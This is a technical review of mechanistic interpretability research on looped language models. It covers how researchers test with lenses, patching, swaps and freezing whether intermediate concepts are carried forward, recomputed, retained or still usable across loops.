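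Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one place at a time can miss such interactions. Let a and b be numbers that summarise the activity at two places, with normal values a₀ and b₀. The second depends on the first through b = m·a + c. Suppose the output also contains the term

(a − a₀)·(b − m·a − c)

If researchers patch only a, the network recalculates b and the second bracket is 0. If they patch only b, a keeps its normal value and the first bracket is 0. The term therefore appears only when they set both values at once. With five places connected in this linear way, single patches miss 71.4% of the dimensions in the set of cubic interactions Kadu and colleagues considered.

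In trained models, the team found no interactions that single patches missed completely, but many were much easier to detect with joint patches. An effect measured with a single patch can still hold when another component changes. In GPT-2 small, for example, changing one attention head altered the measured effect of a later head by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, though the team treats this result as exploratory.

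The two places could also be the same position on successive loops. A patch on one loop might then have no lasting effect because the next loop restores the original content, as happened with Wang and Reid's edits to Ouro. Patching both loops together can reveal an effect that neither patch shows alone.

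## Is the content carried forward or computed again?

Two tests distinguished toy network A from toy network B. One removed the repeated input to see whether the content survived, and the other overwrote the state to see whether the content came back. Researchers can run both tests on trained networks, and can replace the input instead of removing it, but the results are harder to interpret. Overwritten content may seem to come back because the network held a second copy elsewhere, and content may disappear when the input is removed or replaced because that change disrupted the whole computation.

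### Disturbing a maze solver

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran both tests on small networks that solve mazes by applying one block of layers repeatedly. One version receives the maze only at the start, while the other receives it again on every pass, a form of input injection the team calls recall. The researchers added noise to the state, set it to zero, or replaced it with the state from 50 passes on a different maze, and counted how many of the original mazes the networks still solved.

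| | Undisturbed | Noise added | Set to zero | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze given once | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maze given on every pass | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |

The zeros in the first row were unavoidable, because once the state is gone, that network has no other information about the maze. The second version must have rebuilt its solution from the repeated input. After 50 passes, the team moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, and these networks solved the new maze within a few passes.

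The network takes the maze as input again on every pass, but it also carries its partial solution forward. Starting from a state of zeros, the best networks needed about 22 passes on average to find the path, as many as in an undisturbed run. If they rebuilt the whole solution on every pass, one pass would have been enough. How fast content returns is therefore as informative as whether it returns.

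The outcome can depend on more than the repeated input. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, whether puzzle-solving networks escaped a wrong answer after a change of input also depended on the starting state and on how long the changed input stayed in place.

### A lens built from derivatives

To run such tests on a language model, researchers first have to locate the content in its hidden states. Wang and Reid did this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how much a later state changes when an earlier one changes slightly. In the toy network this derivative is simply a, the share of the old state that carries over. In a transformer it is the Jacobian matrix, which differs from prompt to prompt. The lens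 uses the average over many prompts:

J = average of ∂h_target / ∂h_source

To read a state, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's output layer:

scores = U·Norm(J·h)

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Researchers fit a tuned lens to the final output, so on prompts where the model first works out an intermediate concept, the lens tends to show the answer instead of that concept. According to *U-Space* (2026), averaging the Jacobian over ordinary text captures the model's general disposition to express a word, not the word's role in one prompt. The average includes effects on the current and later positions.

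The same matrix provides directions for editing. If u is the output vector for a word such as "Italy", the word's direction in the earlier state is

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

If the unit vector d represents a concept, adding a multiple of d to the state h inserts the concept, and subtracting (h·d)d erases the part of the state along d. Replacing one word's component with another's swaps the two concepts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe such a swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, Gurnee's team replaced its representation of Spanish with one of French. When asked about the passage, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish.

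Gurnee's team compares these representations to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels but point out that recurrent activity sustains the brain's workspace, whereas an ordinary transformer has no such recurrence within a pass. Wang and Reid found similar representations in Ouro and Huginn, so repeating the same weights doesn't prevent them from forming. Wang and Reid make no claim about consciousness. The theory also predicts that content enters the workspace abruptly, but the evidence for this in looped models is mixed. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports abrupt transitions across Huginn's loops, while Wang and Reid found none within the range where their lens worked.

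Averaging the derivative over prompts can hide reuse. Suppose a later state equals the earlier state x on half of all prompts and −x on the other half. The network transmits x perfectly every time, but the average derivative is 0, so a Jacobian lens would show no connection. When the lens fails to carry content from one state to another, the network may still have carried it in a way that varies with the prompt.

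Barez and colleagues note that the lens also works mainly with single tokens and only within certain layers. Wang and Reid add that it can't detect content that the model holds but that isn't affecting the output, because such content contributes nothing to the derivative. They asked the models to keep lists of words in mind, and the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. Another way of decoding with the same lens directions roughly doubled both figures, so the method limits the counts, and they don't measure the models' memory.

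### One node for each application of a layer

An ordinary Jacobian lens has one matrix for each layer, but a looped model applies every layer several times. Wang and Reid treat each application as a separate node in one long network. Layer 10 of Ouro, for example, becomes nodes 10, 58, 106 and 154 over four loops. Ouro has 192 nodes in total, and Huginn, which they ran for 16 loops, has 68. Standard recording code would keep only the state from a layer's last application, and it would not raise an error.

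They computed the average Jacobians from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. When they used Ouro's final state as the target, the lens decoded only punctuation in the first three loops, so they fitted lenses to the states at the end of each loop instead. Ouro's training makes those states decodable, and these lenses recovered meaningful words from the second loop onwards.

They also used the separate lenses to check whether the maps repeat from loop to loop. In Huginn, they compared maps leading to the end of loop 8 with maps leading to the end of loop 12. When both started equally far before their targets, the cosine similarity between the matrices was 0.9991. It fell to 0.43 when they shifted one set by a single loop. A lens fitted on one of Huginn's loops can therefore decode another, so studying the model takes much less work. In Ouro, the average similarity for matched positions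 was 0.885.

The match doesn't show that Huginn carries content forward. The maps describe how a small change passes through the block on average, not what the block receives. One toy network mostly preserves its state and the other mostly replaces it, yet each network's derivative stays the same from pass to pass.

### Italy at the end of Ouro's loops

In the currency riddle, Italy is readable in both the second and third loops of Ouro. If a fixed linear map connected the two representations, Italy should still be readable after multiplying the second-loop state by J, but it wasn't. The Italy component was only about a tenth as strong as in the real third-loop state, and the lens no longer separated Italy from control words. The mapped state as a whole kept 27–46% of its magnitude, so the multiplication weakened the Italy component much more than the rest of the state.

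Distance alone doesn't explain this loss. Wang and Reid ran the same test on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, and Italy survived a span of 39 layers. In Ouro, Italy was lost over spans of similar length (32 to 60 layers), but it survived spans of 11 to 23 layers within a single loop.

Wang and Reid attribute the failure to the training loss applied at the end of each loop. They say a loop converts its results into a form the output layer can decode, and the next loop converts them back into a form it can use. An average linear map could fail to capture this conversion even if the conversion preserved Italy. In that case, Italy would be carried forward in a different code rather than recomputed.

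Wang and Reid also describe later loops as deriving the concept again from the original context. But Ouro receives its prompt only once, so the third loop gets information about the riddle only from the states at the end of the second. Those states might preserve Italy, the boot clue from which the model can infer Italy again, or both. The lens result fits all three possibilities, so they also changed the content directly.

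### Overwriting a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid swapped an intermediate concept for another of the same kind and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In a question about a country's currency, for example, they would replace the country and look for the new country's currency. Swapping the concept throughout loops 2, 3 and 4 changed 38% of the 192 answers as predicted. Swapping it in only one loop changed 21% for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. The same kind of edit changed 42% of answers in Qwen.

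When editing only loop 2 failed, the new answer still reached a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer had returned to first place. This is what we would expect if later loops restored the original concept. Failures after editing only loop 4 need another explanation, since no later loop could have undone the edit. In those trials, the original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

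The results varied greatly by category. The table gives the number of answers that changed as predicted, out of 48 trials per category. Answers in a fourth category, numbers, did not change under any condition.

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 |

For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three remaining loops, so the effect of the edit usually lasted through the two later loops. Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit must cover every remaining loop therefore rests mainly on the results for months and animals. Ouro may have carried the new country forward, or it may have worked out the new answer during loop 2 and carried the answer forward instead.

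Wang and Reid suggest that countries are easier to edit because their directions overlap less, with an average cosine of 0.36 against 0.67 for months. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because a single edit worked much less well for animals than for countries, and the average cosine for animals is 0.39. Doubling the strength of the edits cut the success rate across all three loops from 38% to 7%, probably because such large changes damaged the computation.

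### Erasing a concept in Ouro

Erasure avoids introducing a competing answer. Wang and Reid took 42 questions that Ouro answered correctly and removed either the direction for the concept in the question or a wider set of ten directions. For each state, these ten were the word directions that together best reconstructed it. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| What they erased | Loop 2 only | Loop 4 only | Loops 2, 3 and 4 |
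|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 42 | 32 | 30 |
| Ten directions | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed no answers. Removing ten directions for random words throughout the three loops left 37 of the 42 correct.

After the narrow erasure at loop 2, the later loops always reached the right answer. Wang and Reid conclude that these loops derived the missing concept again. But the loops may instead have used a copy of the concept in another part of the state, or loop 2's representation may not have been necessary.

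Ordinary transformers can also recover from such damage, although their layers don't share weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Some of this recovery comes from rescaling, without any layer rebuilding what was removed. Suppose a state is (3, 4) and its second coordinate supports the right answer. Rescaling the state to length 1, as a normalisation layer roughly does, gives (0.6, 0.8). If researchers erase the first coordinate before rescaling, the result is (0, 1), so support for the answer rises from 0.8 to 1.

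*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect in ordinary models. On the tokens where an attention head mattered most, changes in normalisation could make up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Ouro and Huginn both contain normalisation layers, so an answer that survives an erasure doesn't prove recomputation.

The wide erasure shows that Ouro's later loops need something from the second loop's states and can't replace it. This is expected because Ouro has no input injection, so those states are the only remaining source of information about the prompt. Erasing ten directions at every position may remove the boot along with Italy, leaving later loops no way to work out the country. The random-word control erases the same number of directions but probably less of each state, because Wang and Reid chose the original ten to account for as much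 of each state as possible. Massoli and colleagues' random patches matched both the number of directions and the amount of the state removed.

The same pattern appeared in a version of Ouro-2.6B with extra training in reasoning. Erasing one direction at loop 2 left 97% of its correct answers intact, and erasing ten left 11%. The result holds after further training, but the two versions aren't independent models.

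Together, the Ouro experiments show that a narrow edit often fades as long as enough of the surrounding state remains. They don't show whether the later loops recompute the concept from scratch or recover it from what the earlier loop left behind.

### Cutting and swapping Huginn's input

Input injection makes the question easier to test in Huginn because researchers can change the repeated input without directly changing the state. Wang and Reid first showed that content stays readable. They gave Huginn a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi and used lenses aimed at four points in the run. Tokyo ranked first at loops 2–3, 7, 10–11 and 14–15, each time shortly before the point the lens was aimed at. No single lens worked for the whole run, but Tokyo was readable with at least one of them from loop 2 or 3 to the end.

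Lenses with unevenly spaced targets can create false trends. With only four targets, the number of decodable words on another prompt appeared to rise through the loops because later states were closer to the nearest target. This could be mistaken for Huginn accumulating content. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every loop, the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the run.

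They then scaled down the input from a chosen loop onwards, using eight prompts. At three quarters of the input's normal strength, at least seven of the eight outputs stayed the same. At a quarter or less, none stayed the same, even when the change affected only the last four of the 16 loops. When they removed the input entirely from loop 8, the correct answer's median rank dropped from 11 at loop 7 to 2,749 at loop 8. It then fell to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

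Huginn had already computed the answer by then, so the answer should have survived if the state could preserve it by itself. But the block never received a zero input in training, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create such unnatural conditions, sometimes with misleading results.

Huginn's complete failure at a quarter strength suggests that the altered balance between state and input disrupts the block. A weaker input still points in the same direction, so it should still identify the prompt. In toy network B, which mostly recomputes its state, a quarter of the input would produce a state a quarter of the size, with the same sign. The cut alone is therefore weak evidence that Huginn has no memory.

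Swapping the input avoids this problem by giving the block a real input at full strength. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts of equal length that differed in one word. Partway through a run on one prompt, they began injecting the input from the other. The final output changed to the second prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those with the swap at loop 12. The old answer lost its high rank within about two loops, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

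The swap rules out general damage as the reason the answer changed, because a broken block would be very unlikely to give the predicted new answer every time. It also shows that a different input soon replaces an answer already present in the state.

### What the swap leaves open

Combining one prompt's state with another prompt's input is still unnatural, though less so in Huginn than in most networks. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes Huginn's random starting state as a way to push the model towards a fixed point that depends on the input. Training therefore prepares Huginn to recover from states that contain nothing useful about the prompt, and a state from another prompt is a similar challenge.

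The swap shows what Huginn does when its state and input disagree, which doesn't happen in a normal run. A network that normally carried its answer forward but discarded it whenever the input changed would give the same results as Huginn in both the cut and the swap. Dormant pathways pose the same problem for activation patching, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no independent record of the true mechanism in a real network.

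Erasing content while leaving the input alone helps to rule out such a network. Wang and Reid did this on 28 questions that Huginn answered correctly. Huginn still got 27 right when they removed ten directions in the stretch leading up to loop 12, but none when they did the same in the final stretch. The earlier erasure left Huginn four loops to recover, about as many as the new answer needed to reach the top after a swap, while the final erasure left it no time.

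Recomputation explains all three results: answers survive an early erasure while the input is present, collapse without the input and change when the input changes. A spare copy of the concept or a normalisation effect could also explain the 27 surviving answers, but a spare copy in the state would not by itself explain why answers collapse without the input. Recomputation is the best explanation for Huginn's behaviour on these prompts, though the prompts are few and all the results come from one trained model.

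### A memory of about two loops

Wang and Reid write in their summary that Huginn carries content forward across all 16 loops, but after the input experiments they conclude that it continuously recomputes the content and has a memory of about two loops. The two-loop figure comes from two measurements. A Jacobian lens can decode a state only within about two loops of its target, and after a swap the old answer fades over a similar span.

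Edits to Huginn show the same limit. Wang and Reid repeated the concept swaps in three stretches of the run, each just before the target of a lens. Editing all three stretches changed 25 of 192 answers as predicted. Editing only the last also changed 25, and editing only the middle one changed five. Huginn answered fewer than half of the underlying questions correctly without edits, so some of the failed swaps may reflect its limited ability on the task.

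Another measurement suggests a much longer memory. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, added random noise to Huginn's state, with a tenth of the state's length, and measured how quickly it faded. On average, each loop shrank the disturbance to 0.892 of its previous size. After n loops the remaining share is

0.892ⁿ

which gives 80% after two loops and about half after six. Even after 16 loops, 16% of the disturbance would remain. The same test on three versions of a smaller looped model, and on two ordinary transformers, showed disturbances growing from step to step.

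These results are compatible because they measure different things. Random noise spreads over the whole state, and most of it has nothing to do with the answer. Even 50 of the word directions that Wang and Reid used explain only about 10% of the variance in Huginn's state. The average Jacobian also loses any influence that varies between prompts, so its range underestimates how long a state can affect later ones. After a swap, the new input displaces the old answer, so the old answer may disappear sooner than it otherwise would.

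An answer therefore outlasts the input that produced it by an estimated two loops or so, but traces of an earlier state may remain for longer. Olszowiec and colleagues found that noise in Huginn's starting state changed the wording of its answers, which also points to this.

### Training with and without a repeated input

Ouro and Huginn differ in more than input injection, so Wang and Reid call for comparing training runs that differ only in input injection. Several groups have made such comparisons, but they measured performance and didn't trace individual concepts.

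*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) trained 730-million-parameter models with and without injection, in two designs. One loops only the middle layers, like Huginn, and the other loops the whole stack, like Ouro. In both, injection helped mainly on tasks that depend on details in the prompt. The paper's interpretation is that injection gives later loops continued access to those details, so the state doesn't have to preserve them all. If models without injection lose part of the prompt as they loop, injection should help in this way.

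Other training recipes gave different results. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a model without injection failed to train. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), all four versions with injection had a higher training loss, about 1.90 against 1.78 without it. That comparison covered only training loss and one general method of injection, in which the model joins the original token vectors to the current state and maps the result back to the state's normal size.

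A looped model can therefore learn to work from its own states alone, as Ouro does, but how well it learns this depends on the rest of the design. Better performance with injection doesn't show that the model recomputes a concept on every loop, because the model might carry the concept forward and use the input only to recover lost details, much as the maze solvers kept their partial solutions while receiving the maze again as input.

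## Does content that stays readable also stay usable?

A looped model may still encode a result on later loops, whether it preserved or recomputed it, yet be unable to continue from it. In Fu and colleagues' two-loop transformer, for example, a lens decoded the result of the first step perfectly, but the second step often failed. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine this problem in more detail, using small looped models trained on tasks with many steps.

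### Overthinking

Extra passes can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a failure that Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. Some of their chess networks lost much of their accuracy after about 70 passes. To prevent it, they combined recall, the repeated input described earlier, with progressive training. In progressive training, the network runs for a random number of passes and is then trained only on what it does over a random number of further passes. Because the starting point varies, learning a step that works only on, say, the fifth pass doesn't help the network.

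With both changes, a network trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 passes solved 74% of 201×201 mazes when it ran for much longer. Its state also changed less and less from pass to pass. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that the network would "hold onto this representation" once it had found a solution.

When a network gives a wrong answer after many passes, accuracy alone doesn't show why. The network may never have computed the right answer, may have computed it and lost it, or may still encode it in a state that later computation can't use.

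### A task with a known result at every step

In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Peilong Zhou and colleagues separated these causes by training looped transformers to simulate Mealy machines. A Mealy machine is always in one of a few states. Each time it reads a symbol, a table determines its next state and the symbol it outputs. Here is a machine with two states:

| Current state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
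|---|---|---|
| A | Moves to B, outputs 1 | Stays in A, outputs 0 |
| B | Moves to A, outputs 0 | Stays in B, outputs 1 |

Suppose the machine starts in A and reads 0, 1, 0. The first 0 moves it to B with output 1, the 1 leaves it in B with output 1, and the last 0 moves it back to A with output 0. If the first symbol had been 1, the machine would have stayed in A, and the remaining 1 and 0 would have led to A with output 0 and then B with output 1. Continuing correctly requires only the current state, the table and the remaining symbols.

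The machines in the study had four, six or eight states, and the inputs had up to 32 symbols. Each prompt gave the starting state, the table in shuffled order and the input symbols. At every symbol, the model had to predict the new state and the output, and an answer counted only if both were right. A simulator supplied the correct answers, including the ones expected if the researchers changed a state partway through.

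The model repeats a block of two layers once per input symbol. It receives the input again on every loop, with no signal for position or loop number, and the training loss applies only after the last loop. In the main models, the answer at position 1 first became correct at loop 1, the answer at position 2 at loop 2, and so on. Training on shorter inputs encourages this pattern, because the model has to finish a five-symbol input in five loops, and the first five positions of a longer input go through the same computation.

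### How training affects retention

Zhou and colleagues varied which positions they scored after the last loop. They scored some models only on the last position, some on every position, and some on one randomly chosen position per example. They scored a fourth group on the last position but varied the number of loops in training. They then gave each model 32-symbol inputs and ran it past loop 32. The table shows averages over three models per group.

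| Scored in training | Last answer correct, loop 32 | Loop 40 | Loop 64 | Loop 96 | All 32 answers correct, loop 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 100% | 28% | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Every position | 100% | 100% | 94% | 82% | 74% |
| One random position | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97% | 96% |
| Last position, varying loops | 100% | 100% | 98% | 86% | 30% |

Models scored only on the final position fell to 61% after one extra loop. They computed the final answer on the final loop, so their training never required an answer to stay readable afterward. When training scores a random position instead, the answer at position 5 appears at loop 5, but if it is scored at loop 32, it has to be readable 27 loops later. Both groups had one scored answer per example, so the amount of supervision doesn't explain the difference.

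Varying the number of loops in training also helped in a comparison that kept the total number of training loops almost equal. Six models always trained with four more loops than the input required, and six trained with between zero and eight more. At loop 64, the fixed group got 30% of the last answers right and the varied group got 86%. The fixed group did better at loop 36, the point it had trained for, with 94% right compared with 87%.

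Progressive training did not help here. Two of the three models never got more than 60% of the last answers right at any loop, so their low scores at later loops don't show forgetting. The third reached 100%, then dropped to 27% by loop 96. The models in the last row of the table above had the same training examples and loop counts, but training corrected all their loops instead of only the later ones. These results come from a version of progressive training adapted to a transformer, so they don't show that the method fails in the maze networks it was designed for.

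The team also traced the sudden drop at loop 33. In six models scored only on the last position, 771 answers were right at loop 32 and wrong one loop later. Resetting positions 31 and 32 to their states from loop 31 corrected all 771. Resetting position 31 alone corrected 585, so in most cases the last answer failed because the neighbouring position's state had changed. The double reset largely repeats loop 32, which gave the right answers, so it shows where the failure occurs but not why.

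These scores measure only whether an answer is still readable. The models receive the input on every loop, so they might recompute the answers that stay readable instead of retaining them.

### Used but not retained

A state swap showed that the models with the worst retention still computed correctly. In the two-state example, we would run the model on the machine's input 1, 1, 0 and save its vector at the first position after the first loop. We would then run it on 0, 1, 0 and put the saved vector in the same place. If later steps work from that vector, the model should continue with A and then B, instead of B and then A.

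Zhou and colleagues copied the vector at position 8 on loop 8 from one input's run into another's, using pairs of inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols. They counted only the 237 of 256 pairs whose correct continuations differed. The researchers read each later position at the loop where its answer first appears. For all 237 pairs, all ten models gave the other input's states and outputs at every position from 9 to 32, though each model had been scored in training only on the last position. Copying a vector back into its own run changed nothing.

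So swapping one vector was enough to redirect 24 further steps. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because two continuations can merge partway, and matches after that point don't show whether the swap had an effect. The swap also replaced the whole vector, which may contain more than the machine's state.

Reading all the positions at loop 32 instead would have missed this almost completely. In seven of the ten models, no pair gave a fully correct continuation at that loop, and in the other three only one did. Even in the unmodified runs, an average of only 38% of answers were still readable at positions 9 to 32. A computation can therefore work perfectly while it is running and still score low on a late loop.

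### Readable but not ready to stop

Zhou and colleagues tested the opposite case by freezing each position as soon as its answer appeared. They saved the vector at position *k* after loop *k* and wrote it back after every later loop. The other positions kept updating and could still attend to the frozen ones. As a control, they saved each answer outside the model and did not modify the states.

The saved answers stayed correct, but freezing the states ruined the computation, even in models that retained their answers well. The table shows how often the last answer was correct, averaged over three models per group.

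| | One random position scored | Last position scored, varying loops |
|---|---|---|
| Answers saved outside the model | 100% | 99.9% |
| States frozen when the answer appears | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Frozen one loop later | 80% | 20% |
| Frozen two loops later | 99.8% | 87% |
| Frozen four loops later | 100% | 99.8% |

With four to eight states and two outputs, a random guess would be right 6–13% of the time, so immediate freezing left nothing useful. The effects of a one-loop delay varied widely. Among the models trained on one random position, accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%.

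The errors began at position 3, which computes its answer on loop 3 from the states that positions 1 to 3 had after loop 2. By then, the only effect of freezing is that position 1 has missed its update on loop 2. In models scored on the last position, this missed update alone cut accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors then built up along the sequence. Freezing only the first eight positions was almost as harmful. The last position could still update, but in these models it was right in at most 12% of cases. Later positions therefore depend on something that earlier positions do after their own answers have appeared.

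Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a maze network released by Bansal and colleagues. A maze has no fixed order of steps, so they treated the last pass that changed a pixel's prediction as the pass on which its answer arrived. They then froze each pixel at that point or slightly later, and counted how many of 32 mazes the network had solved after 120 passes.

| Each pixel frozen | 9×9 mazes solved | 33×33 mazes solved |
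|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 19 |
| When its answer arrives | 0 | 0 |
| One pass later | 3 | 0 |
| Two passes later | 28 | 2 |
| Four passes later | 32 | 18 |

Without freezing, the network solved every small maze from pass 25 onwards and never lost a solution. It keeps its answers, as Bansal and colleagues suggested, but its states have to keep changing for a few passes after each answer arrives. The zeros may overstate the damage from freezing, because the network's output layers combine neighbouring pixels. A frozen pixel's prediction can still change, as about 3% did in the small mazes, and one wrong pixel fails the whole maze. The test covers only one trained network.

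### Fresh and aged entities

Liang and colleagues used their relation-chain models to study how a state stops being useful after its answer appears. Training covered at most 11 relations, and the two designs learned different ways to solve the task.

| | Input repeated on every loop | Input given once |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in training | As many as the input has tokens | A random number from 2 to 8 |
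| Location of the current entity | Always at the final marker | At the relation that produced it |
| What advances from loop to loop | The relation that the marker attends to | The position of the newest entity |

The designs also differ in normalisation and other details, so the repeated input may not explain the contrast between them. Zhou's models receive their input on every loop, yet their results appear at successive positions, as in the right-hand column.

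In the design that receives its input once, the researchers compared a fresh and an aged state of the same entity. They took the fresh state when the correct entity's average probability first reached 0.5, and the aged state five loops later. They inserted each state into another position for one loop and checked whether the model applied the next relation to the inserted entity. They scored this by the highest average probability that the resulting entity reached on any later loop.

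The model's output layer still decoded the aged state as the correct entity in 96.9% of cases, but the state was almost useless as a starting point for the next step. The score fell from 0.650 with the fresh state to 0.038 with the aged one.

The team then looked for a general difference between fresh and aged states. For each example they calculated d = h_fresh − h_aged, and from these differences they built one vector:

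v = (average length of d) · (average of d) / ‖average of d‖

This vector points in the average direction from aged to fresh states and is as long as a typical difference between them. Adding it to the aged state raised the score to 0.698, slightly above the fresh state's. Subtracting it from the fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. The vector contains no information about any particular entity, so the aged state must have kept the entity in a recoverable form. But it had lost a property that the next step needs.

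The same vector, estimated from the second entity in each chain, also worked on other entities and at later steps. At the first step beyond the training range, it raised the aged state's score from 0.016 to 0.555. Its effect then weakened, and four steps later the score reached only 0.115. Fresh and aged states also differ in length and other respects, so the vector may change several properties at once.

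The score also depends on the state of the position that receives the entity. When the researchers reset that position to its state before the first loop, the score for a fresh entity fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the reset state still encoded the correct relation almost perfectly.

Two other models trained on similar data showed the same pattern. In one, the aged state decoded correctly in every case, but its score was 0.050, compared with 0.612 for the fresh state. In the other, the aged entity was harder to decode, with 66% correct, so some of the content may have been lost as well as its usability.

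### Live and consumed relations

The patches between loops had already shown that, in the design with repeated input, a relation's state reflects whether the model has used it. Liang and colleagues call the state "live" on the loop when the model applies the relation and "consumed" two loops later. On inputs with 19 relations, the model normally applied the fourteenth correctly in 93.8% of cases. When they replaced the fourteenth relation's live state with its consumed state, accuracy fell to 9.4% because the model tended to skip ahead. Adding a "live" direction, built like the fresh one, restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

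The estimate of the live direction came only from relations 5 to 11, so the model uses the same marker at positions beyond its training range. A separate model trained for repeated arithmetic gave similar results: 92% normally, 17% with the consumed state, and 91% after its own live direction was added.

Losing the live status is useful here because it lets the model move on. The result also helps distinguish carrying information forward from recomputing it. A model with input injection could recover a relation's identity from the input on each pass, but not whether the relation is live or consumed, so its hidden states must carry that status forward.

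These markers deteriorate on long problems. The difference between live and consumed states, measured along the live direction, shrank from 28 at relation 11 to 9 at relation 23. The state at the final marker deteriorated too. On inputs with 29 relations, the model reached the correct entity at relations 12 to 19 in 5.5% of cases. When the researchers replaced the marker's state with the one from a shorter version of the same problem, the figure rose to 83.6%. The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. Among 64 runs with 19 relations, 21 went wrong before the last step, and none of them returned to the correct chain and stayed on it.

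### How long a state stays useful

The two studies appear to disagree because their tests measure different things. In Zhou's models, it was safe to freeze a state two to four loops after its answer appeared. In Liang's, a state was nearly useless five loops after its answer appeared. Freezing a state is harmless if later positions no longer need it, so Zhou's result doesn't show that the state was still usable.

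Other experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a position's content stops affecting later answers once the computation has moved past it. In models trained on every position, they replaced the vector at position 16 with another input's on loop 20, four loops after that position's answer had appeared. Position 21 never switched to the other input's answer. When they instead replaced the vector at position 20, the frontier on that loop, position 21 switched in 93.5% of cases.

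They also ran a test much like Liang's transplants. On loop 20, they reset position 17 to its own state from loop 16, so it had to compute its answer again. They then gave position 16 the other input's vector, taken either from loop 16 or from loop 20. The model's output layer decoded both versions of this vector correctly in every pair.

| Change on loop 20 | Position 17 gives the other input's answer |
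|---|---|
| Fresh vector at position 16 only | 0% |
| Position 17 reset only | 26.2% |
| Fresh vector and reset | 94.6% |
| Aged vector and reset | 26.3% |

The aged vector added nothing to the effect of the reset. The fresh vector worked, but only when position 17 was ready for it, as in Liang's models. In both studies, a state serves as the starting point for the next step only briefly, although its content stays readable for much longer. Freezing the state becomes safe later because its role in the computation has ended, so safe freezing doesn't mean that later steps can use the state freely.

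Neither study identifies exactly what changes in an ageing state. Zhou and colleagues point out that their models receive no position signal, so the changing states may also record timing or order, which later positions could use to find their predecessors. Freezing the states would then stop updates to this record as well as to the content. Liang's live and consumed states are an example of such information. When Liang and colleagues froze all the relation states from one loop onwards, the model kept attending to the same relation for the rest of the run. Zhou's models also add the input to the previous state before each loop, so a similar marker is plausible there. Freezing states in a model that receives position and loop signals would help to test this.

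The results also depend on using tasks in which the model needs every intermediate result. Liang and colleagues included arithmetic in which each step multiplies the current number by a new one, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't have to distinguish them. Their injected model solved longer problems than it had trained on, although the early intermediate numbers were hard to decode. A missing intermediate result here doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost information it would have used.

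### Stopping a position early

Some looped models save computing time by stopping each token position separately. The original Universal Transformer copied a stopped position's state unchanged to all later steps, which is the same as freezing it. In Zhou's models, stopping a position as soon as its answer was correct would have been too early. A method could wait a few more loops before stopping, or save the answer and let the state keep changing, but the second option saves no computation at that position.

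Practical methods rarely stop at the first correct answer, since they have no way to check which answer is correct. Huginn's rule waits until two successive predictions nearly agree, which adds a delay of at least one loop. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* tested a similar rule on a language model with 57 million parameters. Half of its tokens had settled by about loop 6, but 10% were still changing at loop 8. Stopping each token once its output had settled used an average of 4.94 loops and gave the same prediction quality as running eight loops for every token. However, the test still computed all the loops for every token and did not examine the keys and values that later tokens would need during generation.

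In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a stopping gate like Ouro's, which they call a halting head. In one model with 370 million parameters, tokens stopped after an average of 2.8 of eight loops. They compared this model's prediction error, in bits per byte of text, with that of a model without a halting head that ran the same average number of loops for every token.

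| What a stopped token provides on later loops | Difference in error |
|---|---|
| Newly computed keys and values | −0.022 |
| Its last keys and values, reused | −0.020 |
| Nothing | +0.035 |

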